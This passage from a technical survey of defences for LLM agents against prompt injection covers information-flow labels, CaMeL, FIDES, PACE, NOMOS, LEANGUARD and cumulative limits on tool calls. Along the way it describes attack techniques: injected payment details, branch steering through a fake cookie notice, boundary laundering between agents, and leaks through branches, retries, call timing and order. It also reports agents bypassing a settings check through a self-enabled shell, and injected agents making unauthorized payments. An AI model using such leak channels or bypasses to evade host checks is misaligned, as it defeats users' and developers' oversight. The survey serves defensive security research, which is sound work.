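Across two models and two versions of the check, the agents attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases, and none of those changes was saved. Hossain and Mahmud counted the attempts because zero saved changes can also mean that nothing tested the safeguard. In another evaluation of the same software, none of six hostile web pages caused harm, but the model never attempted a call that the safeguard would have blocked.

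The check protects only the settings tool. An agent with a shell can rewrite the settings file directly, and in this software the agent was allowed to enable its own shell. A developer can prevent this by storing the file where the agent's user account can't write, and by not letting the agent give itself a shell.

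## Tracking where data came from

The host can record each value's source, known as its provenance, and use that record to decide whether a call may run. This is useful because restricting tools can't stop an agent from misusing a tool its task requires, and filters that judge text by its wording can't distinguish an attacker's account number from a supplier's.

ToolFence and CapLite partly track where data came from when they compare arguments with the user's request. Information-flow control, which computer security researchers developed in the 1970s, tracks the origin of all data. The host labels each value when it arrives and copies the label to everything made from that value.

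### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each value two labels. The first marks the value as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it, and the second lists the people who may read it.

When a program combines two values, the result gets the stricter label in both respects. It counts as trusted only if both values are trusted, and its permitted readers are the people on both lists:

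readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol may read a budget, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read a contract. Then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If an outsider wrote part of the contract, the summary is also untrusted.

The host applies two rules when labelled data reaches a tool:

- A tool that changes something runs only if the decision to call it and all of its arguments are trusted.
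- A tool that sends data runs only if everyone who would receive the data may read it.

The second rule limits the damage from an injection by blocking the agent when it tries to send a private file to a stranger. It doesn't stop the payment to account B, because that payment reveals no secret. The first rule does stop it, because account B came from an attacker's message. But if the host treats the bill as untrusted because it came from outside, the first rule also stops the payment to account A. To allow the payment to account A and block the one to account B, the developer needs a finer label, such as "from the file the user named".

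### Labels in an ordinary agent loop

In ordinary code, it's easy to see which values went into a result. An LLM's output may depend on anything in its context, so the safe choice is to give the output the strictest label on anything the model has read. Under this rule, once the model reads one email from a stranger, every later tool call is treated as untrusted.

Costa and colleagues measured how this affects an ordinary agent running GPT-4o on AgentDojo. With both kinds of rule in force and no attack present, the share of tasks completed fell from 93.3% to 20.0% in the Slack suite and from 98.8% to 37.5% in the banking suite. No attacks succeeded, but few developers would accept an agent that fails most of its tasks, so the untrusted text has to stay out of the context of the model that chooses the calls.

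### CaMeL, step by step

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by a name such as `$email-summary-1` and never reads the output itself.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) acknowledges a flaw in this design. If the quarantined model looks up Bob's email address in meeting notes, an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then sends Bob's document to the attacker.

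Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind added labels to address this. Their system is CaMeL, from the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, and it works like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
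3. When the program needs a value from free text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a specified type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Anything computed from the value inherits these labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, the arguments and their labels. The policy allows or denies the call, and the host can ask the user about a denied one.

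For the bill example, the program might look like this:

```python
bill = read_file("bill.txt")
account = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Which account should be paid?", bill, AccountNumber)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=100)
```

The interpreter would label the values as follows:

| Value | Where it comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `100` | The user's request | Trusted |
| `bill` | A file that an outsider wrote | Untrusted |
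| `account` | The quarantined model's reading of `bill` | Untrusted, inherited from `bill` |

If an attacker sends a message to request a payment to account B, it has no effect because the program never opens the message. If the attacker adds a line to the bill to request the user's tax records, the quarantined model reads that line but can only return an account number.

An attacker who changes the bill can still get account B paid. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would prevent this, but it would also interrupt the payment of every legitimate bill.

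Because the program exists before any tool runs, the host can also check it in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the labels through every path of the program and rejects it if, for example, an untrusted recipient could reach the messaging tool. The privileged model then gets a description of the offending path and tries to repair the program. This avoids running a plan that would fail at its last step. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe programs.

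The split can also improve privacy. Willison notes that the quarantined model can be a small one on the user's own machine, so the company that runs the privileged model never receives the contents of the user's email.

### CaMeL's results, then and since

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original AgentDojo tests. In one, a document told the agent whom to pay, which CaMeL's guarantees do not cover. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the quotation happened to match the text that AgentDojo's code searches for. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance in those tests as comparable to that of an undefended agent.

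Later tests mostly confirmed CaMeL's security but found a much larger drop in completed tasks than first reported. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when it was not under attack. In the ToolFence tests, Li and colleagues also recorded no successful attacks against CaMeL on AgentDojo, but CaMeL cut the share of tasks completed from 66.3% to 43.1% on Qwen3-max and from 59.8% to 37.1% on Llama 3.3 70B.

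CaMeL was less effective against attacks that AgentDojo doesn't include. When it ran on Qwen3-max, 12.3% of MCPTox's attacks and 35.2% of AgentLAB's succeeded. MCPTox hides its instructions in tool descriptions, which the privileged model reads while it writes the program, so separating the two models doesn't protect against these attacks.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking suite and worked out which part of the design stops which attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs of user task and attack, the attack needs a call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. Fixing the program in advance should defeat these attacks without any policy. The labels and policies matter for the other 47 pairs, where the attack may need only calls that the program already makes.

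With one model, MiMo-v2.5, only 3 of 141 runs on those 47 pairs ended in a successful attack, even with the policies off. Two attacks from the supposedly safe group also succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any tool. Turning the policies on stopped every attack but roughly halved the share of tasks completed, to 37.5%. That is a large loss for stopping a handful of fixed attacks, though an attacker who knew the design would concentrate on the 47 vulnerable pairs.

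CaMeL is also slow. On 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, Li and colleagues measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task, 12.95 times the undefended agent's 6.31 seconds. They attribute the difference to repeated rounds of code generation. Token use rose much less in an earlier test with GPT-4o. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

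### False data in a permitted step

The quarantined model can still give false answers, even though it is isolated. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. One of the emails contains an instruction to write an empty summary, which the quarantined model follows. The agent makes the correct tool call and sends the message to the correct person, but the message is useless. A policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of an outsider's email.

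Garby and colleagues let programs make such exceptions openly. Their agent, Randori, can "endorse" an untrusted value, which marks it as trusted from then on and leaves a step in the program that a reviewer can find. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

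Without endorsement, this attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks that require the agent to act on a file, because the forged file and the real one have the same label.

### Leaks through the branches of a program

A program can reveal a secret without copying it anywhere. This one sends a harmless greeting only if the user's balance is above 10,000:

```python
rich = True
unsure = True
if balance > 10000:
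    unsure = False
if unsure:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("someone@example.com", "Hello")
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. When the balance is high, the program sets `unsure` to false, so the interpreter marks `unsure` as secret. The program then skips the line `rich = False` and never changes `rich`, so the interpreter leaves `rich` marked as public and allows the email to be sent. The recipient learns from the greeting that the balance is above 10,000.

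Garby and colleagues point out this gap, which security researchers have known about since the 1970s. An attacker would have trouble getting such code into a CaMeL program because the privileged model doesn't read the attacker's text. The gap therefore weakens CaMeL's guarantee more than its resistance to injection in practice.

They also found that CaMeL's retries can leak information. If a program fails, an ordinary loop outside the interpreter starts another attempt, and CaMeL does not track the information that passes through this loop. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Twenty attempts could identify one value out of about a million (2²⁰).

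Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language for agents and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its labels don't have the first kind of gap. The proof doesn't cover information leaked by whether a program finishes, or values that a program has endorsed.

#### Steering the agent into a branch

An attacker who can't add a step to the program may still be able to choose among the steps it contains. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking.

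A typical program for such an agent includes a step that closes a cookie notice if there is one. The researchers drew a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model reported a notice and returned its position, and the program clicked on the advertisement, which led to the attacker's site. It is hard to write a policy for `click(x, y)`, because the call could close a window or delete a file, depending on what is at that position.

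The researchers also tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking other models to verify the position, but versions of the attack got past both checks.

Programs for these agents are also much longer, averaging 41.1 tool calls compared with 4.9 on AgentDojo, because the privileged model must prepare for every screen that might appear. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks, a small model had a success rate of 24.4% without the defence and 29.0% with the defence and three attempts per task. With the defence and one attempt, the rate counted the same way was 22% (51 tasks completed plus 30 that OSWorld counts as successes by default).

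### FIDES and tasks that depend on what the agent reads

If a user says "do the tasks due today in my to-do app", the privileged model can't write the whole program in advance, because the tasks are in the app. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right calls depend on what the agent finds. The calls depend on it in 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks, but in only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks.

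Microsoft's FIDES keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model chooses one call at a time. The host hides part of a tool result only if that part's label is stricter than the label of the model's current context. It replaces the hidden text with a name such as `#read_emails_0.body`. The model can use this name as an argument, and the host fills in the text when it runs the call. A policy can then require a trusted recipient for an email but accept an untrusted body.

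Suppose a user asks the agent to check the last three emails and add any meeting they request to the calendar:

1. The agent reads the emails, and the host hides their contents.
2. The agent has an isolated model check whether there is a meeting request. The isolated model can answer only yes or no.
3. The agent looks at the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another hidden value.
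5. The agent calls the calendar tool with that hidden value.

A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so the agent can read it safely. FIDES labels each value with its type, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but reject an untrusted sentence. The attacker can still make the answer wrong, or supply false meeting details. If the agent opens a whole email instead, its context becomes untrusted and the policies restrict what the agent can do next.

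#### How FIDES performed

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against the undefended agent. Hiding untrusted text reduced this to 21 even with the policies off, and none succeeded with the policies on. (AgentDojo's own code counted three, which the researchers judged not to be real successes.)

The researchers used a single attack template and did not adapt it to FIDES. That matters less than it would for a filter, because the policies depend on labels and not on the attacker's wording. A bigger weakness is that they labeled a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, while a developer of a real agent has no list of attacks to work from.

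| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 20.0% | 47.6% |

These figures are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden values. The policies rarely block travel tasks, so they didn't lower the ordinary agent's score. With OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. The tests left out the restriction to fixed answer types, so they don't show how well the yes-or-no step works.

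Choosing one tool call at a time can use many tokens. When Foerster and colleagues adapted both designs to computer use, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sends the full history to the planning model at every step.

### Several CaMeL agents working together

When an agent hands part of a task to another agent, the second agent treats the message it receives as its user's request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can undo CaMeL's protection even if every agent uses CaMeL.

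In one example, a team of three agents ran on GPT-5.2: a coordinator, one that reads a database and one that sends notifications. The user asked the team to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

The database agent and the coordinator both handled the data correctly, without showing it to their privileged models. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, after the instruction "Send this summary to Julie via Slack". The notification agent's privileged model read the whole message as a trusted request and wrote a program that also sent the email. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

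They also prove that the same problem arises in any team where one agent has a tool that returns untrusted data and agents can use what they read when writing messages to one another. In any such team, some user request will let the untrusted data shape another agent's program.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts:

```python
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to Julie via Slack.",
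    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The second agent's privileged model reads only `message`, but its program can also use `summary`, which keeps its original labels. The interpreter blocks any call in which `message` depends on a tool result.

To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent uses CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
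|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Boundary laundering caused every successful attack in the middle column, but there were only about nine in 4,745 runs. Ordinary CaMeL therefore provided nearly all the protection in this test. But the attacks weren't designed to cross from one agent to another, and an attacker who knew about the flaw could target it. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, which suggests that the attacks were also too weak to test the newest models.

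Multi-CaMeL's extra protection reduced task completion only slightly more than CaMeL alone. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points with CaMeL and a further 0.85 with multi-CaMeL.

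Most of the failures happened because the coordinator wrote its program before seeing any data. In some, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the program then used without detecting the mismatch.

The tests had no data policies switched on, so they measured only whether attackers could add steps to a program. Multi-CaMeL also inherits the flaw with skipped branches, but the current version avoids the other leak because it doesn't retry failed programs. The design covers only teams in which each agent takes orders from one other agent. It would need to be extended for agents that share a memory or message each other freely.

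### PACE: checking influences in an ordinary loop

*PACE*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the ToolFence researchers), keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the model reads untrusted text and chooses its next call as usual. Just before each call runs, the host makes two checks.

The first checks what influenced a proposed call. The host records the values the agent has encountered and where each came from. It compares the call's arguments with this record and builds a graph linking sources to arguments and arguments to effects. If a path leads from an untrusted or secret source to an unsafe effect, the host looks for the least disruptive way to break the path, which usually means blocking the call.

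The second check is whether the user's request authorizes the call. The host works out what the call would do and compares that with permissions derived from the request, including the resource, arguments, budget and expiry time.

The influence check can miss a connection if the model rewrites what it read. It detects a secret in several standard encodings, but not one that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. CaMeL avoids this problem because its interpreter records how the program computed each value, so it doesn't have to recognize the value later.

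#### The tested system and the proved one

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, PACE cuts every influence path it has recorded and allows only authorised effects. But the proof covers a stricter version than the one tested, which can restore a call that the influence check blocked if the authority check approves it, and can repair some calls without rechecking them.

An experiment with 1,167 cases shows why. These are the AgentDojo results, on Qwen-3.8-27B:

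| Checks in use | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Influence only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Authority only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Full system | 0% | 67.2% |

The influence check by itself stopped nearly all useful work. On AgentDyn, it proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 calls, and the agent could complete its tasks only because the authority check overrode many of those cuts. Costa and colleagues had the same problem with labels in an ordinary loop. The authority check, which resembles the matching in ToolFence, provided most of PACE's practical benefit.

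On the full AgentDojo benchmark, the most successful group of attacks succeeded in 0% of cases on Qwen, 5.1% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 8.1% on GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 48% to 100% for the undefended agents. The share of tasks completed fell by at most three percentage points. It fell much more in the smaller experiment on AgentDyn, from 66.7% to 33.3%.

The PACE paper also reports that up to 36% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDojo, whereas *SecureClaw* and the ToolFence paper both report that none did. The high figure may come from how the PACE researchers set up the competing defences. In their tests on a benchmark of web tasks, FIDES had a higher attack success rate than no defence with all three models (40% against 19% on Qwen, for example). A correctly configured FIDES shouldn't make an agent so much easier to attack.

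#### The adaptive test

Li, Wang and colleagues also ran an automated search for attacks that would get past PACE. It covered 30 pairs of a user task and an attack on one model, with up to 50 runs per pair. The search succeeded on 21 pairs against the undefended agent and on none against PACE, which blocked all 157 attempts to make the attacker's call.

With only 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends up to 11.4%. The attacker's goals were also all actions that the user's request didn't authorise, which the authority check is designed to catch. The search didn't include attempts to put false data into a permitted call.

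## Limits on amounts and sequences across calls

A series of calls can do harm even if each call passes every check. If an agent may refund up to 50 dollars at a time, a thousand refunds can cost the company 50,000 dollars. An agent can also leak a secret in pieces, as in the split attacks that Lan and colleagues tested. Different kinds of calls can also be harmful in combination. In the example from Adam and colleagues, the agent leaked a private key by copying a configuration file and later publishing the project.

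*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into checks on tool calls. In AgentDojo's simulated bank, the system allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in the account's history. In one task the user had only asked a question, but an injection led an agent running Llama 3.3 70B to make four payments of $10,000 to recipients in the history. All four passed because no rule limited the amount of a payment or the total.

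### What the host has to remember

To notice a harmful series, the host needs a record of earlier calls. What it stores depends on the rule:

| Rule | What the host stores |
|---|---|
| At most 400 dollars in refunds a day | The running total, including refunds still in progress |
| At most ten different recipients a day | The set of recipients so far |
| No outside email after reading payroll | Whether the agent has read payroll |
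| Reply only to the person who wrote the email | The sender's address, saved from the earlier call |
| Each approval works once | Which approvals the agent has used |

*Trident* (2026), a defence that divides an agent's work among three models, keeps this record as an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. In the paper's example, the agent must read an email from the user's manager before it can reply. Reading the email moves the automaton to a new state and saves the sender's address, and the agent can then reply only to that address.

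The record is useful only if an attacker can't write to it. NOMOS fills its record from tool results and the user's messages, and ignores anything the agent asserts. So if an attacker plants a note that the user has approved a transfer, NOMOS doesn't count it as an approval, even if the agent repeats it.

### Limits on totals

A cumulative limit caps a total across calls. If the agent has used *S* of a limit *L* and proposes a call for an amount *a*, the host allows the call only if

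*S* + *a* ≤ *L*

As with a cost budget, the host should reserve the amount before it runs the call, and it should reject negative amounts.

Refunds show why a count isn't enough:

| Limits on refunds | Most the company can lose in a day |
|---|---|
| 20 a day | No fixed maximum |
| 20 a day, at most 50 dollars each | 1,000 dollars |
| 20 a day, at most 50 dollars each, 400 dollars in total | 400 dollars |

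The first two rows follow from the earlier bound *N* · *h*. A limit on the count alone does not limit *h*, and adding a maximum of 50 dollars per refund gives 20 × 50 = 1,000 dollars. The daily limit on the total lowers this to 400 dollars, even without the other two limits. They are still worth keeping, because with only a limit on the total, one mistaken refund could use up the whole day's allowance. With a maximum of 50 dollars per refund, that takes at least eight refunds, which gives someone more time to notice.

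If the company normally refunds about 200 dollars a day, a daily limit of 400 dollars will rarely interrupt legitimate work. A patient attacker could still take 400 dollars every day, or 12,000 in a month, so the company may want a monthly limit too. An attacker can also use up the daily limit to stop real customers from getting refunds.

Limits on records are harder to enforce, because the host may not know how many rows a query will return. The host can require the agent to state a maximum, then reserve that many rows from the agent's allowance and release the unused ones after the query. Zhang's Agent libOS limits data by counting the bytes that a process reads and writes in files and exchanges with tool servers. It counts them against the limits of that process and every process above it, so an agent can't get a larger allowance by starting helper processes.

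A limit on the number of different recipients an agent can email works well against mass phishing. It doesn't stop the agent from sending a thousand emails to one stranger, so it needs to be combined with a limit on the number of messages or the amount of data sent.

### How much information a call can carry

Because size caps do little to protect passwords and keys, the host has to narrow the arguments instead. An argument carries at most

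log₂(number of possible values) bits

Suppose an agent files support tickets that an attacker can read, and the only argument it chooses is a priority from 1 to 8. Each call can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits through that argument. Leaking a 128-bit key this way takes 43 calls, because 42 carry only 126 bits. If the host allows 20 calls, at most 60 bits can pass through the argument, and the attacker must guess the other 68 bits from about 3 × 10²⁰ possibilities.

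Suppose the ticket also has a description of 1,000 characters, each from an alphabet of 64 symbols. The description can carry 1,000 × 6 = 6,000 bits, enough for 46 such keys in one call, so the 20-call cap does not prevent this leak.

Even without free text, an attacker may learn more than the 60 bits, because other features of the calls carry information:

- **Choice of tool.** If the agent can choose among four tools and the attacker can see which one it used, each call carries two more bits.
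- **Order.** If the agent has to send the same notice to ten people, it can do so in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which carry almost 22 bits.
- **Timing.** If the agent makes one call a minute and the attacker can see in which second it arrived, the timing carries log₂ 60 = 5.9 bits per call. Over 20 calls, that is 118 bits. Together with the 60 bits from the priority, this is more than enough for the whole key.

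Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that an agent running under *Sapien*, their policy engine from Google, could leak information through the order and timing of its calls. The host can hide both by sending calls in a fixed order at fixed times, which adds some delay.

A refusal that the attacker can see also carries information. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) bounds each message at log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits, where |*D*| is the number of permitted values and the added 1 covers all other values. With eight permitted priorities, the bound is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits per call.

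Trident keeps a running budget of bits, but it measures influence in the opposite direction, from untrusted text to the agent. The planning model never reads untrusted text and can only query another model that must choose from a fixed set of answers. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among three suppliers uses 1.58. Signals such as a failed call count against a second budget. If the two budgets total *b* bits, an attacker can steer the agent into at most 2ᵇ different courses of action. The researchers proved this limit with the proof checker Lean.

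This bound is too loose to offer much protection by itself. On a benchmark whose tasks depend on what the agent reads, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone, and 19 bits can distinguish more than 500,000 possibilities. Branch steering needs only one bit if the policy permits the harmful branch. The researchers replayed recorded runs to estimate the effect of capping each budget at 32 bits. With GPT-4.1, and with every approval request granted, attack success fell only from 4.1% to 3.1%, while the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%. When the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, no attack on this benchmark succeeded, even without the caps.

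Trident leaves metering outgoing data to future work. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps a running record of how much information an agent's output could carry.

### Rules about earlier calls

The host can enforce "no outside email after reading payroll" by setting a flag when the agent opens a payroll file and refusing outside email from then on. Encoding or splitting the data doesn't help an attacker, as with an allowlist, because the host refuses the email whatever it contains. The agent can still email an outsider before reading payroll.

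The rule is crude, however, because once the agent has read payroll, it can't send even harmless emails, like one to a caterer about lunch. The rule also has to cover every other way the agent could send data out, such as web requests, shared files and calendar invitations.

Other rules allow a call only after an earlier one. In one of Sapien's examples, a user asks the agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent has to list the transactions first, and the refund's recipient and amount must then be a sender and an amount from the past week's list. As in ToolFence, an LLM writes the policy before the agent reads anything untrusted.

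Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent, then checking whether each policy left any way to carry out the attack. This is stricter than running a fixed set of injections, because the result doesn't depend on how well the injections were written. Across four models, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. On Toolathlon, a list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many. The agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without it.

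General rules work less well than rules written for one task. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs. Each rule requires prior approval for a certain kind of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a benchmark where a chain of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful one. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs, and 79.2% of those in the banking suite.

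Most of these false alarms arose because AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action whether or not it fitted the task. The test is therefore weak evidence of how such rules would perform in a host that records approvals.

In the same study, an attacker who could write to the history planted one line in it. That line defeated a simple check of where values came from in 94% to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues prevented this by tying each value to the lookup that returned it.

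### Permissions that work once

A one-use permission expires when the agent uses it. In Trident's main example, the agent may make one payment of up to $5,000 to a supplier, and only to the account in the company's own records. If the supplier also asks for a small damage fee, the agent needs the user's approval for a second payment. That approval covers the exact payment shown and works only once.

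*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) marks a permission as used before the call runs, as ToolFence does to prevent a repeated payment. If the call's outcome is unknown, the permission stays used.

NOMOS goes further and uses up a confirmation even if the call fails, because a retry may differ from what the customer approved. In one run, a customer confirmed a flight booking, the call failed because of badly formatted data, and NOMOS blocked the agent's attempt to retry without asking again. The agent could have asked for a new confirmation, but it transferred the customer to a human instead.

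### LEANGUARD: enforcing rules over history

LEANGUARD, published in November 2026, checks each proposed call against a policy written in Lean, which consists of permits, requirements, and forbids. The host runs a call only if at least one permit applies, every relevant requirement holds, no forbid applies, and no check fails because of missing or malformed data.

Rules can refer to the past in three ways:

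| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PREVIOUS | Something held at the last relevant event | The agent's last action on this order was to look it up |
| ONCE | Something happened earlier | The agent has looked up this reservation |
| SINCE | A condition has held ever since some event | Nobody has changed the order since the customer confirmed |

Each operator can cover a limited period, or only events that concern the same customer or order. The researchers proved that, for every possible history, the program's decision matches the policy's formal meaning. The proof doesn't show that the policy is right.

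Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Without LEANGUARD, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls in 1,390 runs. Seventeen of these broke a rule about earlier events, for example by cancelling a flight before looking it up. The true total is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't check from the recordings whether customers had consented. With LEANGUARD, the agents carried out no forbidden calls, which follows from its design.

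When LEANGUARD's refusals included the rule the agent had broken, agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without LEANGUARD, a difference that could be due to chance. When the refusals gave no reason, agents completed 68.9%. Including the rule also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents were less likely to try the same thing again.

#### Injections and lost work

On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct injections from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect ones from 22.3% to 3.8%. But it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had given the agents no permission to change anything, so tasks such as booking a trip could not succeed. Most of the protection may come from this restriction, which does not require rules about earlier calls.

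The telecom tasks are better evidence because they rarely require changes. On these tasks, LEANGUARD reduced the success rate of direct injections from 55.1% to 2.4%, and the agents completed about 75% of harmless tasks with or without it.

In all 289 attacks that still succeeded on DTap, LEANGUARD allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, for example a false bill amount, and checks on tool calls cannot stop this kind of harm.

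#### Repairing a refused call

LEANGUARD can also search for a similar call that the policy allows. For example, if an agent has spent $60 of a $100 budget and proposes to spend another $70, the search can suggest $40 instead, as long as a smaller amount still suits the task. Every suggestion comes with a proof that the policy allows it.

In a replay of refused calls from τ²-bench, 252 of the 1,613 policy refusals came from a wrong argument value. The search repaired 88 of these, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of the repairs, it redirected a refund to the customer's original payment method. The agents never received these suggested repairs, so the test doesn't show whether they would help agents finish more tasks. Most of the other refused calls lacked something that editing couldn't supply, such as the customer's approval or an earlier lookup.

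### NOMOS: turning a written policy into rules

Companies often have written policies already, and NOMOS (October 2026) converts these into rules that ordinary code can enforce:

1. Code splits the document into clauses.
2. An LLM proposes rules for each clause, choosing from a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times, and NOMOS keeps the rules that most runs agree on.
3. Code checks whether each rule can work with the available tools, and repairs or rejects it if not.
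4. NOMOS saves the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The third step is necessary because an LLM can write a rule that makes the agent useless. One clause required the agent to identify the customer first, and the LLM turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers. Code found similar defects in 29 of 79 proposed rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. In a separate test without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could never have worked.

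A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong. For the telecom company, the LLM turned "check that the bill is overdue before requesting payment" into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rule on recorded runs, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful tasks.

Violations were measured with a separate set of handwritten rules. With an agent running a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, NOMOS cut the share of changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent made far fewer changes (116 instead of 353) but still completed more tasks (47.6% instead of 39.2%), though that difference could be due to chance. The shop agent completed about as many tasks with NOMOS as without it.

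The size of the reduction depends partly on how one reads the policy. The main figures assume that each change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced, the violation rates without NOMOS are lower, at 36.8% and 13.6%, but NOMOS still reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

NOMOS blocks much more legitimate work when the agent has to act on what it reads. On AgentDojo's Slack suite, it stopped every attack but cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 90.5% to 14.3%. Users there often ask the agent to open a link or message a channel it finds in the workspace, but the rules permit only targets the user has named. On the travel suite, the share fell only from 75% to 70%.

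### When the record starts again

A cumulative limit, like a per-request call cap, is weak if its count restarts. An agent limited to 60 bits per session can leak a 128-bit key in three sessions. The host should therefore tie the total to whatever the limit protects, such as the account that pays the refunds, and store it in a database that outlasts the session.

Rules about earlier calls have the same weakness. If an agent reads payroll on Monday and saves notes to a file, the file is still there on Tuesday but the flag is gone. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested attacks that pass through files in this way. The attacks succeeded in 64.7% of 1,890 runs, even though the agents started later sessions with an empty conversation history. The host can close this gap by storing the flag with the file. Trident similarly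 treats anything an earlier task wrote as untrusted.

Agents that work together need a shared record for sequences as well as for budgets. If one agent reads payroll and another sends the email, neither has broken the rule by itself. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) criticises existing safeguards for judging each message without memory of earlier sessions or related agents.

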